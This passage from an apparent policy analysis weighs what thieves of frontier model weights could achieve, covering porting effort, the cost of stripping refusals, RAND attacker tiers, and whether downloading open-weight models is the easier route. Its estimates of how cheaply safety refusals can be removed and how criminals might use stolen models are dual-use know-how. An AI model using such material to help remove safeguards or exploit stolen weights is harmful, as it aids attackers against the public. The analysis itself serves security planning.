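After Abliterlitics published these findings, everyone who used the same files could benefit. A thief working alone who made the same mistakes would have to notice them without help. The testing took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, spread over three and a half weeks, or roughly 13 hours for each of the thirteen models. Editing a model of that size usually takes much less time, so a thief who edited the model without testing it would skip most of the work.

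The loss of specialised versions is harder to value. A popular released model may have versions for dozens of languages and professions, but most would be irrelevant to a thief with one purpose. If the thief needs one specialised version, the loss is roughly the cost of making it, which was estimated at $4,000 to $8,000 in rented chips for the LoRA run on Kimi K3. A thief who wanted to sell the model to customers with many different needs would lose much more.

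A thief who works alone seems to lose little in refusal removal, since one competent person can repeat most of that work for hundreds of dollars. The thief could lose considerably more in speed and reliability, especially if the model's design is unusual. Lower speed would matter mainly to a thief who wanted to serve many users.

Once the stolen model runs correctly, the thief can also use it for some of the work, such as writing code, generating tests and grading answers. It would not help with the initial port, although the thief could use another AI model for that.

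### Four kinds of thief

How much this matters depends on who has the model. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five categories by the resources behind a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions. The smallest operation involves roughly one person with some security experience, several days and up to $1,000. The largest involves roughly 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

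These figures cover only the theft, and a thief would need more money to use the model afterward. At the earlier estimate of $17,500 a month for an eight-chip server, $1,000 would rent one for less than two days and $10,000 for about 17 days. A criminal group with $1 million could rent one for nearly five years. The table combines RAND's categories with these costs. The entries on hardware, staff and outside work are estimates, because RAND did not assess what each attacker could do with a model.

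| Thief | Resources for the theft, based on RAND | Likely hardware | Likely staff | Need for outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State agency** | From 100 people for a year with up to $10 million, to 1,000 people for years with up to $1 billion | Government data centres or many rented servers | Many hackers; model engineers on staff or hired | Low, after it has found the engineers |
| **Rival laboratory** | About ten people for several months with up to $1 million, or more with a state's help | The large clusters it already uses | Engineers who train and run similar models | Very low |
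| **Criminal group** | About ten people for several months with up to $1 million | One or a few servers, rented or hijacked | Hackers; probably few model engineers | Moderate for a familiar architecture, high for a new one |
| **Individual** | One person for days or weeks with up to $1,000 to $10,000 | A rented server for short periods, or a slow setup at home | One person | High, unless that person is a model engineer |

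The top row covers two of RAND's categories. RAND thought the leading countries in cyber operations could carry out the smaller kind more than 100 times a year. It also reports that the FBI director had implied that China employed more than 175,000 hackers. These figures describe hacking, not the supply of model engineers. A country with a strong AI industry could borrow engineers from its companies, but other countries might have the weights for some time before they could use them well.

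RAND has no separate category for rival laboratories. It puts industrial espionage organisations in the same category as major criminal groups, since both might have about ten experienced people. After the theft, however, a rival laboratory would be in a very different position from a criminal group, because it could treat the stolen model much like one of its own. It would mainly lose the small advantages of having thousands of other users, such as early warning of rare faults.

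Outside work would help a criminal group more than any other thief. The group could afford the hardware, but its members are skilled at breaking into systems rather than running large models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is of limited use to a thief without enough computing power, data and engineering talent, but that such a thief could sell it to someone better equipped. The same is true of weights, though to a lesser degree, because running a finished model takes much less than training one. A criminal group might therefore sell what it stole to a state or laboratory that could do the work the group could not.

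Individuals vary more than the table shows. Most could do very little with a model that needs a server, although two desktop computers like the ones that ran Kimi K2 Thinking might have just enough memory to hold a four-bit copy of a model like V4-Pro. RAND places insiders, such as the developer's employees, in the same category as criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have much less money and equipment than those groups, but they already have access. A researcher who took the weights might know the architecture well enough to write the code from memory, and would then lack hardware rather than skill.

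The categories are also two years old. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking possible for many more people than the language models of 2025 had, including those without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, most participants had struggled even with AI help. Stealing a leading model is much harder than the tasks in such studies, but the finding weakens the assumption that anyone able to steal one must also have a skilled team. If less organised thieves could succeed, more of those holding stolen models would need help to use them.

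### Downloading an open model instead

A thief who finds the stolen model too hard to use can instead wait for open-weight models to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. The other estimates mentioned earlier ranged from six to twelve months. The thief could then legally download a model of roughly the same general ability, along with working code, bug fixes and probably several versions with the refusals already removed.

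Time spent porting the stolen model shortens this lead. If it took a month to get the model running properly, a four-month lead would leave the thief three months with a better model than the public could download. Volunteers needed up to five months to add Qwen3-Next to llama.cpp, and a thief who took that long would finish after the average open model had caught up. A fast team working with a familiar architecture would keep nearly all of the lead.

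The four-month lead is an average across many abilities, so it could be longer in the area a thief cares about. Michigan Public gives cybersecurity as a possible example. The leading closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were becoming good at both finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and fix flaws might have an advantage over attackers using open ones. A stolen copy would remove that advantage until open models caught up or the companies had fixed the flaws. An unreleased model could give a thief an even longer lead.

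For most individuals, an open model is the better choice. They can pick one that fits their hardware and avoid a difficult crime, and somebody else has probably already edited it to remove refusals and tested it. Many criminal groups would also choose an open model, since few scams need the best one. A group planning a small number of very profitable break-ins might still want the stolen model.

A rival laboratory or a state has more reason to prefer the stolen model. Every competitor can download the open model, so it gives none of them a lead. Even three months with a better model could make the theft worthwhile for a state that wanted to attack well-defended networks, or for a laboratory that wanted to speed up its research before a competitor did. In the research case Banerjee describes, the thief's progress could also outlast the original lead.

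These thieves also need the least help from volunteers. For the people who would lose the most by working alone, open models are generally a good substitute, while those with the strongest reasons to steal can mostly do the work themselves. The main exception is criminal groups after unusually valuable targets, which might want a leading model badly enough to steal it but lack the engineers to use it well.
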